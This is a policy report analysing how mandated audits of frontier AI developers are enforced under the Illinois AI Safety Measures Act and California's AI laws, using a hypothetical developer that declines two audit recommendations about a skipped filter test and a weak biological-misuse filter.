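# When AI developers ignore auditors: enforcement gaps in mandated audits of frontier AI

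## How a mandated audit works and where its recommendations can be ignored

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A mandated audit is an outside examination that the law requires such a company to arrange. The auditor studies how the company handles catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, then reports problems and recommends fixes. Legislators have not always settled the separate legal question of whether the company must follow those recommendations.

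Definitions of "frontier" vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it trails the best available by no more than a year on a broad set of capability tests. Legislators have tended to prefer quantities that are easier to prove. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The heavier duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These larger developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Measures that reduce a risk, such as a misuse filter, stronger security for the model's weights or a delayed release, are called mitigations.

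Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Members of Congress have proposed national requirements, but none had become law by late 2026 (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). Six large technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. They later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). Breaking such a promise may embarrass a company, but it does not violate an audit law.

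### Audits, evaluations and inspections

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean any activity that measures or characterises a model or the organisation that runs it. A typical model evaluation is narrow. For example, testers might ask a model several hundred dangerous biology questions and count how many the misuse filter blocks.

An audit covers much more of the company. The auditors may repeat that test, but they also check whether the company ran it when it had committed to, and whether the people who approved the release saw the result. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both activities require deep access to non-public information. An auditor can verify a claim with only the claim and the evidence, but evaluating a practice also requires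 a standard, and many AI mitigations have no agreed standard.

A government inspection differs in who does the work and what that person can do next. An inspector is a public official, usually with a legal right of entry, whose employer can often issue orders. A private auditor works under a contract with the company and has no power beyond the report. Many industries mix the two. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. Stein and colleagues explain in a longer version of the paper that public bodies in aviation are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it, while private auditors collect and judge the security information on radio-frequency devices and public bodies only judge the auditors. (They also use "audit" broadly enough to cover evaluations and inspections, so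 the word needs some care from one paper to the next.)

### The chain from legal duty to sanction

A complete audit process has seven steps: a legal duty, the auditor's access, a finding, a recommendation, the developer's response, a check that the problem is gone, and a sanction if it is not.

A company's legal duty determines what an auditor can measure it against. A procedural duty requires a step, such as hiring an auditor or publishing a report, while a substantive duty requires a result, such as keeping a risk below a stated level. The Australian government's proposal of November 2026 has some of each. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, which is procedural, and to identify and manage serious risks, which is closer to substantive. There is no draft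 legislation yet, so it is unclear how much "manage" would require. California's frontier AI law leans towards procedure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what the companies claim. An auditor under such a law will spend much of the time comparing a company with a document that the company wrote.

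An auditor's access determines how firm its findings can be. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, ranging from lower levels where the auditor relies heavily on information from the company to the highest, where the auditor could rule out material deception. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. A developer that dislikes a finding can therefore easily reply that the auditor did not see everything.

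A finding is the auditor's conclusion that something is wrong or missing. In a deviation finding, the auditor concludes that the developer did not do what the law or its own framework requires. In an adequacy finding, the auditor concludes that the developer did what it promised but the mitigation is too weak. A recommendation is the auditor's proposed remedy. A developer can accept a finding and still have good reason to decline the recommendation, because the remedy may cost too much or a cheaper one may work as well.

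Much of the writing on AI audits covers enforcement only briefly. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting evidence, and judging it in a report, and they leave out enforcement for brevity. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, go further with the example of a hypothetical insurer whose AI system charges higher premiums in certain parts of town. The auditor traces the problem to old accident data and draws up a plan to remedy it, and later audits monitor compliance. The insurer in the example follows the plan, but the harder case for a legislator is an insurer that ignores it.

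*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a scheme for auditing AI research that AI systems have helped to automate, and sets out in unusual detail what happens after a finding. Management may appeal, and a review board may send in a second audit team. The company must address any final result other than a pass. Each required fix has a deadline and an executive responsible for it. When that executive believes the work is done, the auditors return for a follow-up limited to that fix, and the audit's restrictions end only after they have verified it. Delay therefore keeps the company under restrictions, which seems appropriate. The scheme's weakness is that the company's own engineering and research leaders are accountable for enforcing those restrictions, so it still depends on the good faith of the people under audit.

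Follow-up checks can also come too late. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. If the law requires one audit a year and no follow-up, nearly a year can pass before an auditor looks at the same problem again, quite possibly in a different model.

Sanctions come last, and several authors treat them as part of what makes an audit worth having. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software for analysing DNA evidence, treats the audit as part of a wider process in which the audited body faces consequences or is otherwise responsible for acting on the results. *No One to Blame* (2026) draws on interviews about AI deployments in general and points to enforcing consequences as the critical bottleneck once someone has diagnosed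 a failure of accountability. It also cautions against relying on sanctions alone, since heavy ones can put people off engaging with accountability at all. In an audit, staff who expect every candid answer to lead to a fine will give fewer candid answers.

A legislature can choose which of the seven steps carry a penalty. Suppose a statute fines a developer for failing to hire an auditor, withholding documents or failing to publish the report. A developer that hires a good auditor, hands over its documents and publishes the full report complies with the statute even if it follows none of the auditor's recommendations. The Illinois General Assembly left this gap in its list of penalties, which does not include a fine for declining a recommendation.

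### Five kinds of enforcement hook

An enforcement hook is a provision that lets a regulator impose a consequence for a particular act or omission. Five kinds, ranging roughly from weak to strong, can apply when a developer declines an auditor's recommendation.

**Publication of the finding.** The developer must let outsiders read what the auditor concluded. The regulator can punish concealment, but pressure to fix the problem has to come from customers, insurers, investors or the press. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses a version of this called "audit advocacy", in which auditors tell an audience the results in the hope of change, and treats it as the sanction stage of an audit. Publication works best when readers can withhold something the developer wants, such as a government contract, and worst when redactions have removed the detail readers need to form a judgment.

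Under a **comply-or-explain** rule, the developer must either carry out the recommendation or give written reasons for not doing so. Ignoring a recommendation without explanation becomes an offence, but giving a poor reason does not, unless the law also lets somebody reject that reason.

Under a **duty to correct**, the law obliges the developer to fix what the auditor found, normally by a deadline. Missing the deadline is a violation, and the regulator does not first have to decide whether the fix was a good idea. But this gives a private auditor something close to the power to make rules for one company, so the developer needs a way to appeal.

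Under a binding order, the regulator reads the auditor's report, forms its own view and requires a specific measure. A developer that disobeys the order faces punishment. This is fairer to the developer, because the auditor's opinion is only evidence and a public official takes responsibility for the demand, but it is much more work for the regulator. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union, though they describe the estimate as rough.

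A regulator could suspend a developer's licence or take its model off the market, and few companies would hold out for long against that. But the regulator needs either a licensing system or the power to prohibit sales. Withdrawing a model also harms every business that relies on it, so officials are likely to hesitate except in an emergency.

The ranking is approximate, because a duty to correct backed by a trivial fine may influence a developer less than a published finding that drives away a large customer.

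### One developer, two findings

A hypothetical developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion. Its models have a biological-misuse filter, which blocks requests for help making biological weapons. The law requires an audit, so the developer hires a competent auditor, who reports two findings.

Finding A is a deviation finding because the developer promised in its framework to test the filter before each release but skipped the test for one release. The auditor recommends running the missing test and holding back future releases until their tests are done.

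Finding B is an adequacy finding. The developer ran every test it had promised, and the framework sets no pass mark, but the auditor judges from the results that the filter is too weak and recommends a stronger one.

The developer declines both recommendations.

Turnover matters because legislators set some fines as flat sums and others as a percentage of turnover. The developer takes in 20 billion dollars a year, or 1 million dollars about every 26 minutes, so a flat fine of 1 million dollars gives it little reason to delay a release. A fine of 1 percent of turnover would be 200 million dollars.

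Finding A is fairly easy to prove because the developer promised a test and there is no record of one before the release. If the law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, the regulator has a case. But the penalty is for skipping the test, so the developer can pay it and still decline the recommendation. If the law also lets developers revise their frameworks freely, the developer can delete the promise before the next release.

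With Finding B, the regulator cannot point to a broken promise. Suppose the filter stopped 90 of 100 dangerous requests. The auditor thinks it should stop at least 99, and the developer answers that 90 is enough because there are other safeguards behind the filter. Both are relying on the same test results. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica journalists argued that it was unfair to Black defendants because its false positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated across groups, which is a different definition of fairness. More data would not have settled the argument because the two sides had not agreed on what the tool had to achieve.

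The same difficulty follows Finding B through every kind of hook:

| Hook | Finding A: the skipped test | Finding B: the weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Readers learn a fact that the developer can hardly dispute | Readers see an auditor's opinion beside the developer's rebuttal |
| Comply or explain | The developer has to justify a broken promise in writing | The developer writes that it considers the filter sufficient |
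| Duty to correct | The developer runs the test, and anyone can confirm it | The developer improves the filter slightly and calls it corrected |
| Binding order | The regulator orders the test | The regulator has to choose a level of protection and defend it, perhaps in court |
| Loss of permission | The regulator restores permission once the test is done | The regulator has to decide how strong a filter is strong enough to restore it |

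A stronger hook therefore helps less with Finding B than it might seem to, because the regulator has no standard to apply. If a statute, a regulator's rule or the framework required the filter to stop 99 requests in 100, Finding B would become a deviation finding and the regulator could handle it like Finding A. A broader substantive duty, such as a duty to have "effective" mitigations, would help somewhat, but the parties would then argue about what counts as effective.

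Stein and colleagues recommend that developers set the pass mark themselves by committing, before the audit, to specific actions for specific results on a quantified scale. But where the law penalises developers only for breaking their commitments, the regulator can enforce a pass mark only if the developer has written one down.

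## Illinois: an annual audit with no duty to act on its recommendations

The Illinois Senate approved the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to hire auditors until 2028.

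Some summaries of the Act contain errors. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) puts the property damage threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than $1 million, but the Illinois General Assembly's text sets it at more than $1 billion. Other summaries misstate points that affect what the state can do with an audit.

### What the auditor checks

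Under Section 10(d), a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The duty to have a frontier AI framework also starts on 1 January 2028. The Act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

The auditor examines compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the text is narrower. Section 10 contains the duties to write, publish and follow a framework, to publish a transparency report with each new model, to send the state regular summaries of the risks from the developer's own internal use of its models, and to avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report safety incidents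 to the state is in Section 15 and the protection of whistleblowers is in Section 20, so an auditor can leave both alone. (The framework does have to cover how the developer responds to incidents.)

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the results. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act does not set up a register of approved auditors or require a developer to explain why it has changed auditors, so a developer that disliked one auditor's recommendations could hire a different one the next year.

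Auditors also need "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, seems to have had this in mind. CBS News reported him saying that both small specialist firms and the big international accounting firms could do the work.

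The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. But the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. "Materials" most obviously means documents. An auditor who wanted to test the biological-misuse filter directly would have to argue that access to the model was reasonably necessary for checking compliance, and the developer could answer that the records of its own tests were enough. Those records probably are enough for Finding A, the skipped test, but for Finding B, the weak filter, the auditor would be relying on the developer's own measurements.

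### What the auditor reports

The auditor's main task is to describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. The Act does not define the phrase. The auditor must also describe and explain any "material deviations", give the reasons for them, and add any recommendations for improving the developer's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance".

The Act provides for recommendations on how to comply better, which is different from advice on how to make a model safer. Holding each release until its promised tests are done is a recommendation of this kind, but building a stronger filter is not, unless the framework promised a filter of a certain strength. The Act doesn't forbid an auditor from recommending the stronger filter anyway. But the developer negotiates the contract and can limit the work to what the Act requires, in which case Finding B may never reach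 the report.

The auditor must also assess in detail the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have real authority. This is the closest the auditor comes to judging quality, but it concerns the controls that keep the developer to its framework, and a company can have excellent controls for following a weak framework. The rest of the report covers the audit itself: who worked on it, their conflicts of interest, the methods and information they used, and the lead auditor's signature.

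Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, first proposed a different audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), dated 11 May. Eight days later she replaced it with a second text, also published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), whose audit provisions became part of the Act.

| | Version of 11 May | Version of 19 May, and the Act |
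|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| What the auditor has to report | "any identified instances of noncompliance" | "material deviations" |
| Who may audit | A third party that follows best practices | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer |
| Deadline for publishing the report | None | 30 days after the developer receives it |
| Redactions in the copy the state can request | Only those that federal law requires | The same ones the developer may make for the public |
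| Subject of recommendations | Policies and processes for compliance | Policies and processes for compliance |

The later version has better rules on who the auditor is and when the public sees the report, but weaker rules on how much the auditor must report and how much of the report the state can read. According to CBS News, the later amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. It is unclear which of them wanted the wider redactions. Neither version required the developer to act on the auditor's recommendations.

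### Five things a developer can pay for

Section 25 contains the Act's main penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. The list was the same in the first version as in the Act. It has five items:

| A large developer can face a penalty if it... | Would declining a recommendation count? |
|---|---|
| fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the Act requires | No, provided the developer publishes the audit report properly |
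| makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with its framework | Only if the developer also misdescribes the problem |
| fails to have an independent audit performed as Section 10(d) requires | No, because the audit has taken place |
| fails to report a critical safety incident | No, and if the weakness later causes an incident, the penalty is for failing to report it |
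| fails to comply with its own framework | Only if the framework already required what the auditor recommends |

A developer does not commit any of these five violations by declining a recommendation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security ("the agency" from here on). It does not have to respond to the recommendations or tell anyone whether it accepts them.

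Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, praised the bill for its "enforceable accountability". The phrase fits the duties to hire an auditor and publish the results, but the bill does not require developers to act on the auditor's recommendations.

A developer could promise in its framework to carry out its auditor's recommendations or to answer them in writing, though the Act does not require this. Breaking that promise would be a failure to comply with the framework.

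### Findings A and B under the Act

Suppose the developer releases a model on 1 March 2028 without running the filter test it promised in its framework. The auditor delivers a report with both findings on 1 September. The developer publishes a redacted copy by 1 October but declines both recommendations.

The Attorney General has a good case on Finding A, because the developer failed to comply with its own framework and Section 25 has no exception for small or isolated failures. The auditor might well conclude that the developer "substantially complied" overall, since it kept most of its promises, but that would not prevent a lawsuit over the one it broke. The severity of the violation affects only the size of the penalty.

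Winning that case would not get the test done, because Section 25 does not mention a court order to run a test or hold back a model. The law does give some indirect support to the auditor's other recommendation, to hold future releases until their tests are complete. Each later release without a promised test would be a new breach with a higher maximum penalty, as long as the promise stays in the framework.

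Finding B is much harder for the Attorney General to act on. Section 10(a) requires only that the framework describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including applying mitigations and reviewing whether they are adequate before deciding to deploy a model. The developer must define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the level of biological capability that would be a serious concern, but not how strong the safeguards must be once a model reaches them. A framework that says the company will apply a filter and have senior staff review its adequacy probably meets the requirement, though the Attorney General could argue that without a pass mark for the filter it is not a "compliant document".

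The ban on false statements offers a slightly better route. If the developer announced that its filter reliably prevents biological misuse after an auditor had told it that 10 dangerous requests in 100 get through, the Attorney General could call the announcement misleading. The ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The developer would argue that it sincerely considers 90 percent sufficient, given its other safeguards, but a written warning from its own auditor makes this harder to believe. The main legal effect of Finding B in Illinois may therefore be that the developer can keep the weak filter but has to describe it more carefully. It cannot avoid the subject, because the transparency report for each new model must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. To reduce its legal risk,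 it could publish the 90 percent figure without calling the filter reliable.

### A standard the developer can rewrite

Section 10(b) requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year and lets it make changes at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The developer does not need the state's approval beforehand, and the Act sets no standard for an adequate justification.

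The hypothetical developer could weaken its testing promise soon after the audit. On 15 October 2028 it replaces "we will test the filter before each release" with "we will test the filter where we consider it appropriate". By 14 November it publishes the new text and explains that it wants to focus testing on the riskiest models. In December it releases another model without a test. The Attorney General can still sue over the March release, when the old promise was in force, but has no such claim over the December release. The auditor who arrives in 2029 will check the developer's conduct against the weaker text and may find full compliance.

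Public embarrassment is the main restraint on weakening a framework after an audit. Anyone can compare the two versions, and a company that weakens a biological safeguard weeks after an unfavourable audit will face questions. Some of its customers may also care. But a developer can reduce that risk by writing a vague framework from the start. A competitor whose first framework promised tests "where appropriate" would not have received Finding A.

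The same incentive affects developers that want to follow their auditor's advice. If the developer accepts Finding B, strengthens the filter and writes a 99 percent pass mark into its framework, a later model that scores 98 percent may put it in breach. The same score would not put it in breach if it had strengthened the filter without changing the framework, so a cautious legal department would choose that option. The Act therefore gives developers a reason to avoid the specific, measurable commitments that Stein and colleagues recommend.

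Much of the reasonable defence of this design comes from its industry critics. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposed the audit requirement because private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards or certifications. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, argued for the trade association NetChoice that complying with the audit requirement in time would be impossible. If an audit against the developer's own promises draws these complaints, an audit against an outside standard of safety would draw stronger and more justified ones. A court might also be reluctant to uphold a fine for something like Finding B, because the fine would rest on one auditor's opinion. On this view, a legislature should begin with the modest checks that auditors can perform reliably and add judgments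 of adequacy once better benchmarks exist.

That seems a good reason for not fining the developer over Finding B. It is less convincing for Finding A, where the benchmark is the developer's own promise, which nobody disputes. A legislature could have required developers to correct deviations from their own promises without settling any scientific question. The lack of benchmarks also does not explain why a developer may leave its auditor's recommendations unanswered, since a developer can give written reasons without an agreed standard.

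### What the state can read

The Attorney General has to know about a finding before suing over it, but the Act gives the state only a redacted copy of the audit report. The agency and the Attorney General may request access to the report, "subject to the redactions permitted under subsection (g)", which are the same redactions the developer may make for the public. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* instead describes the state as receiving full audit reports.

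The developer may redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the original text.

Public safety is a good reason to keep the test results of a biological-misuse filter from the public. A published list of the ten requests that got past the filter would help anyone planning an attack, and even the 90 percent figure might encourage people to keep trying. That reason hardly applies to a state Attorney General, yet under the Act that office receives the same redacted version. A developer could honestly remove most of Finding B on safety grounds and leave the state with a note that a passage about biological safeguards is missing.

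Section 15(f) makes this more puzzling because it exempts "any unredacted version" of an audit report held by the agency or the Attorney General from Illinois's Freedom of Information Act, under which people can request government documents. It also exempts any of the auditor's working papers that the state obtains. The exemption for unredacted reports would be pointless if the state could never hold one. Legislators were most likely providing for developers that hand one over voluntarily, or for a lawsuit in which the Attorney General obtains one as evidence. Careless drafting is also possible, since the same list of exemptions protects employee reports "made under Section 30", but Section 30 doesn't cover employees and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20.

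If the Attorney General suspects that a developer has redacted too much, the first item in Section 25 may help. A report with unnecessary redactions arguably does not comply, so publishing it could bring a penalty. However, it is hard to prove that a redaction was unnecessary without having read the redacted text.

Employees can also tell the state what the redactions hide. Section 20 protects staff who work on safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General or the agency. It also protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken the law. An engineer who thought the company was wrong to dismiss Finding B could therefore report it. The state would then learn what the auditor had found, but it still could not penalize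 the developer for the weak filter itself.

### One enforcer and small penalties

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties in Section 25, and the Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. The agency that receives the audit reports cannot fine anyone for what is in them. Under Section 18, it can impose some penalties after notice and a hearing, but these concern paperwork and fees. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the Attorney General as the Act's exclusive enforcer, which is accurate except for these agency penalties.

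From 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the agency before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois, and must pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. The agency can charge $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file one or to correct false information in it, and can add an amount equal to any unpaid fees. A developer needs a current statement to operate, much as it would need a licence, but the Act does not let the agency withhold or cancel the filing because of a bad audit. The Act also gives the agency no general power to make rules about audits or mitigations.

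The larger penalties in Section 25 have a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the hypothetical developer, those sums are 0.005 percent and 0.015 percent of its $20 billion annual turnover. For a developer just above the $500 million threshold, $3 million is about 0.6 percent of turnover, but the companies with the most capable models tend to be much bigger.

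The first penalty deters little, as a rough comparison with the cost of delay shows. Suppose a new model would add 1 percent to the developer's turnover, or $200 million a year. Each day of delay then puts off about $550,000 of revenue, so a two-day test costs more than the maximum penalty for skipping it. The comparison leaves out legal fees and bad publicity, which could easily exceed the penalty and may be what a company fears most about a state lawsuit.

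Penalties for repeated violations add up slowly. The Act does not explain how to count violations, but if each untested release is one, ten would cost the developer at most $28 million, or 0.14 percent of turnover. Its maximum liability would not pass 1 percent until the 68th violation. An Attorney General might try to count each day of non-compliance as a separate violation and reach that number within three months, but the wording of Section 25 does not clearly support this.

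### What the state can still do

The Attorney General's most direct option is to sue the developer for deviating from its framework and use the audit report as evidence. A report that describes the deviation, explains the auditor's methods and bears the lead auditor's signature is a good start to a case, and much more than the Attorney General would have without an audit. Even a small penalty would mean that a court had backed the finding. The developer might then prefer to run the test rather than defend its refusal in public a second time.

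Section 30 preserves developers' duties under other laws and the state's existing remedies, but it does not name any particular law. To act on Finding B, the Attorney General would need to identify a law that the weak filter violates, which may be difficult before the filter has contributed to any harm. The audit report could matter much more after a disaster, because it would show that the developer had received a warning and a proposed fix. The developer must keep the unredacted report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, so the evidence should still exist.

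The agency could also try using the disclosure statement, which developers must renew every year, to ask which audit recommendations they have carried out and why they declined the others. This would be a weak version of comply or explain. Section 18(b) requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the Agency", which may allow such a question. Developers would probably object that the rest of Section 18 is about identity and ownership, and a court might agree.

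A federal law could replace the Illinois audit. Section 17 lets a developer comply with the Act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the agency has designated as equivalent, if it requires independent audits at least about as strict as those in Illinois. If Congress passed a law requiring developers to correct audit findings, and the agency designated it, a developer that chose this route and then ignored a finding would also violate the Illinois Act. Even then, the list in Section 25 has no item that clearly covers such a violation. Didech has said that he would prefer strong federal regulation to 50 different state laws, but CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes both what Congress will do and whether President Trump would sign the result as uncertain.

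The state legislature can act without waiting for Congress. Under Section 15(g), the agency must report to the General Assembly and the governor by 1 January 2029 and every year after, and may recommend changes to the Act. It can include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could count how many recommendations developers had declined, as far as it can tell from the redacted reports. The first report is due only a year after the audits begin, when the agency may have seen one audit from each developer or none. The agency will probably need a second round of audits to tell whether developers fixed what the first auditors found.

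## California: registered auditors, voluntary audits and the November 2026 proposals

Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor but has few rules about who the auditor is. Two California laws of September 2026 cover who may audit AI systems and what an audit report must contain, but no California law requires a developer to commission an audit. A developer that declines an auditor's recommendation does not break either law, and its main risk is a lawsuit if something later goes wrong. Two months after signing those laws, Governor Gavin Newsom released proposals for mandatory audits, state safety standards and a power to shut models down.

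### Three laws and a voluntary audit

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A signing announcement from the Governor of California (2025) adds that the law protects whistleblowers and lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. SB 53 is largely similar to the Illinois Act but has no equivalent of the Illinois audit. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that requires transparency without imposing regulatory control.

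Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulates auditors. According to Mondaq, from 1 January 2029 nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not take on work if a financial, business or employment interest would probably impair their objectivity, and they may not review their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company within the past year.

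Under AB 1405, a California auditor that identifies a deficiency must include a measure to remedy it in the report, and must describe whether the company followed its own internal safety standards. In Illinois, the auditor adds recommendations if there are any. Finding A, the skipped test, would fit a California report well, since SB 53 obliges the developer to follow its framework. Finding B would fit less well, because a weak filter is not obviously a failure of the controls that state law requires.

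On the same day, Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), which creates a higher tier of auditors called independent verification organizations, or IVOs. To qualify, an auditor must show the state that it can assess AI risks and choose suitable ways to measure them, so Finding B would more naturally come from an IVO. No IVOs exist yet. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), issued nine days later, gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the application criteria. The register of ordinary auditors is due by 1 December 2027.

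The state's new powers apply almost entirely to auditors. The agency can investigate a registered auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the Attorney General, and it can suspend or end an IVO's designation. Neither law gives it a similar power over a developer that ignores a competent auditor's advice. (California's privacy agency, by contrast, has made rules on audits that businesses themselves must complete.) The agency might not learn that a developer had ignored the advice. Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods, governance and funding, but Mondaq's account of the contents does not include recommendations that developers declined.

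A large developer will often have an audit report anyway, because Illinois requires one from 2028. SB 813 directs the agency to let companies reuse audits they obtained to meet substantially similar requirements, after an analysis of any gaps. The hypothetical developer's Illinois audit could therefore give it some legal protection in California, along with a written record of whatever it declined to do.

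### How a declined recommendation could reach a court

SB 813 offers developers one incentive to hire an auditor. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, the fact that it had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The audit does not give the company immunity. Mondaq says the exact meaning of the provision is unclear, but that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

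Suppose the hypothetical developer hires an IVO in 2028, receives Findings A and B, and declines both recommendations. A year later someone gets a dangerous request past the biological-misuse filter, uses the answer to make a toxin and injures several people. The victims sue the developer for negligence, arguing that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injuries. Courts have not settled how far an AI developer is responsible for what its users do, so the victims might lose before the court considers the audit report.

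If the case goes ahead, they first need the report. The developer does not have to publish a voluntary audit, but each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. AB 1405 also requires registered auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. A developer could try to keep a review secret by having its lawyers commission it as part of their legal advice, but it would then struggle to use that review as evidence that it had taken care.

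The victims would use the report to show that the developer knew about the weakness and had been offered a specific remedy. Both are normally difficult for an outsider to prove. The developer would reply that it hired a qualified auditor when no law required it to, which SB 813 makes relevant, and that it had sensible reasons for keeping the existing filter. A judge or jury would then decide whether the refusal was reasonable. The refusal would be much easier to defend if the developer had written down its reasons at the time, such as the number of legitimate researchers a stronger filter would block. SB 813 doesn't require written reasons, but a careful lawyer would advise keeping them.

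The victims must also show that following the recommendation would have made a difference. According to Finding B, the existing filter lets through 10 dangerous requests in 100, and the recommended one would let through 1. If the recommended filter blocks everything the existing one does, there is a 9 in 10 chance that it would have stopped any single request that got through. Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not, and 90 percent is well above that threshold.

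The argument is weaker if the attacker was persistent. If each request has an independent 1 in 100 chance of getting past the stronger filter, an attacker who made 69 attempts would probably have got past it too. A developer that logged hundreds of attempts could plausibly say that the attacker would have succeeded anyway, but it would then have to explain why it did not notice the attempts.

Finding A is less useful to the victims because they would have to show that running the missing test would have led the developer to change something. The developer maintains, in response to Finding B, that 90 percent is enough, so it can argue that it would have considered the test result acceptable and released the model anyway. In Illinois, by contrast, Finding A is the easier one to pursue.

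A lawsuit like this is slow and can only follow an injury. *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Stein and Harris, 2025) suggests that courts could take from a few years to more than a decade to work out who is liable for harm from AI. The damages from a catastrophe might also exceed everything the developer owns. Beyond that point, a worse disaster costs the developer nothing more, so liability is weakest as a deterrent against the largest harms.

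SB 813 gives developers a reason to accept an auditor's recommendations once they have them, but it also gives a developer that expects a bad report a reason not to ask for one. A developer that follows its auditor's advice has good evidence of care. One that never hires an auditor lacks that evidence, but it also has no report to hand over to the other side. A developer that hires an auditor and ignores it may be worse off than either. Investors may partly counteract the incentive to avoid an audit. Mondaq advises them to check for both unresolved deficiencies and the absence of an audit before investing in an AI company.

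### Findings A and B before any harm

Finding A is a breach of SB 53 even if nobody has been hurt, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the Attorney General must first learn of the breach, and California's state offices may receive nothing from a voluntary audit unless an employee comes forward or the Attorney General demands the documents in an investigation. Illinois, by contrast, receives a redacted copy of each audit report.

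The state would have even weaker grounds to act on Finding B under SB 53, because the law sets no minimum strength for a filter. The Attorney General would have to rely on general laws that are not specific to AI.

### The Attorney General's suit against OpenAI

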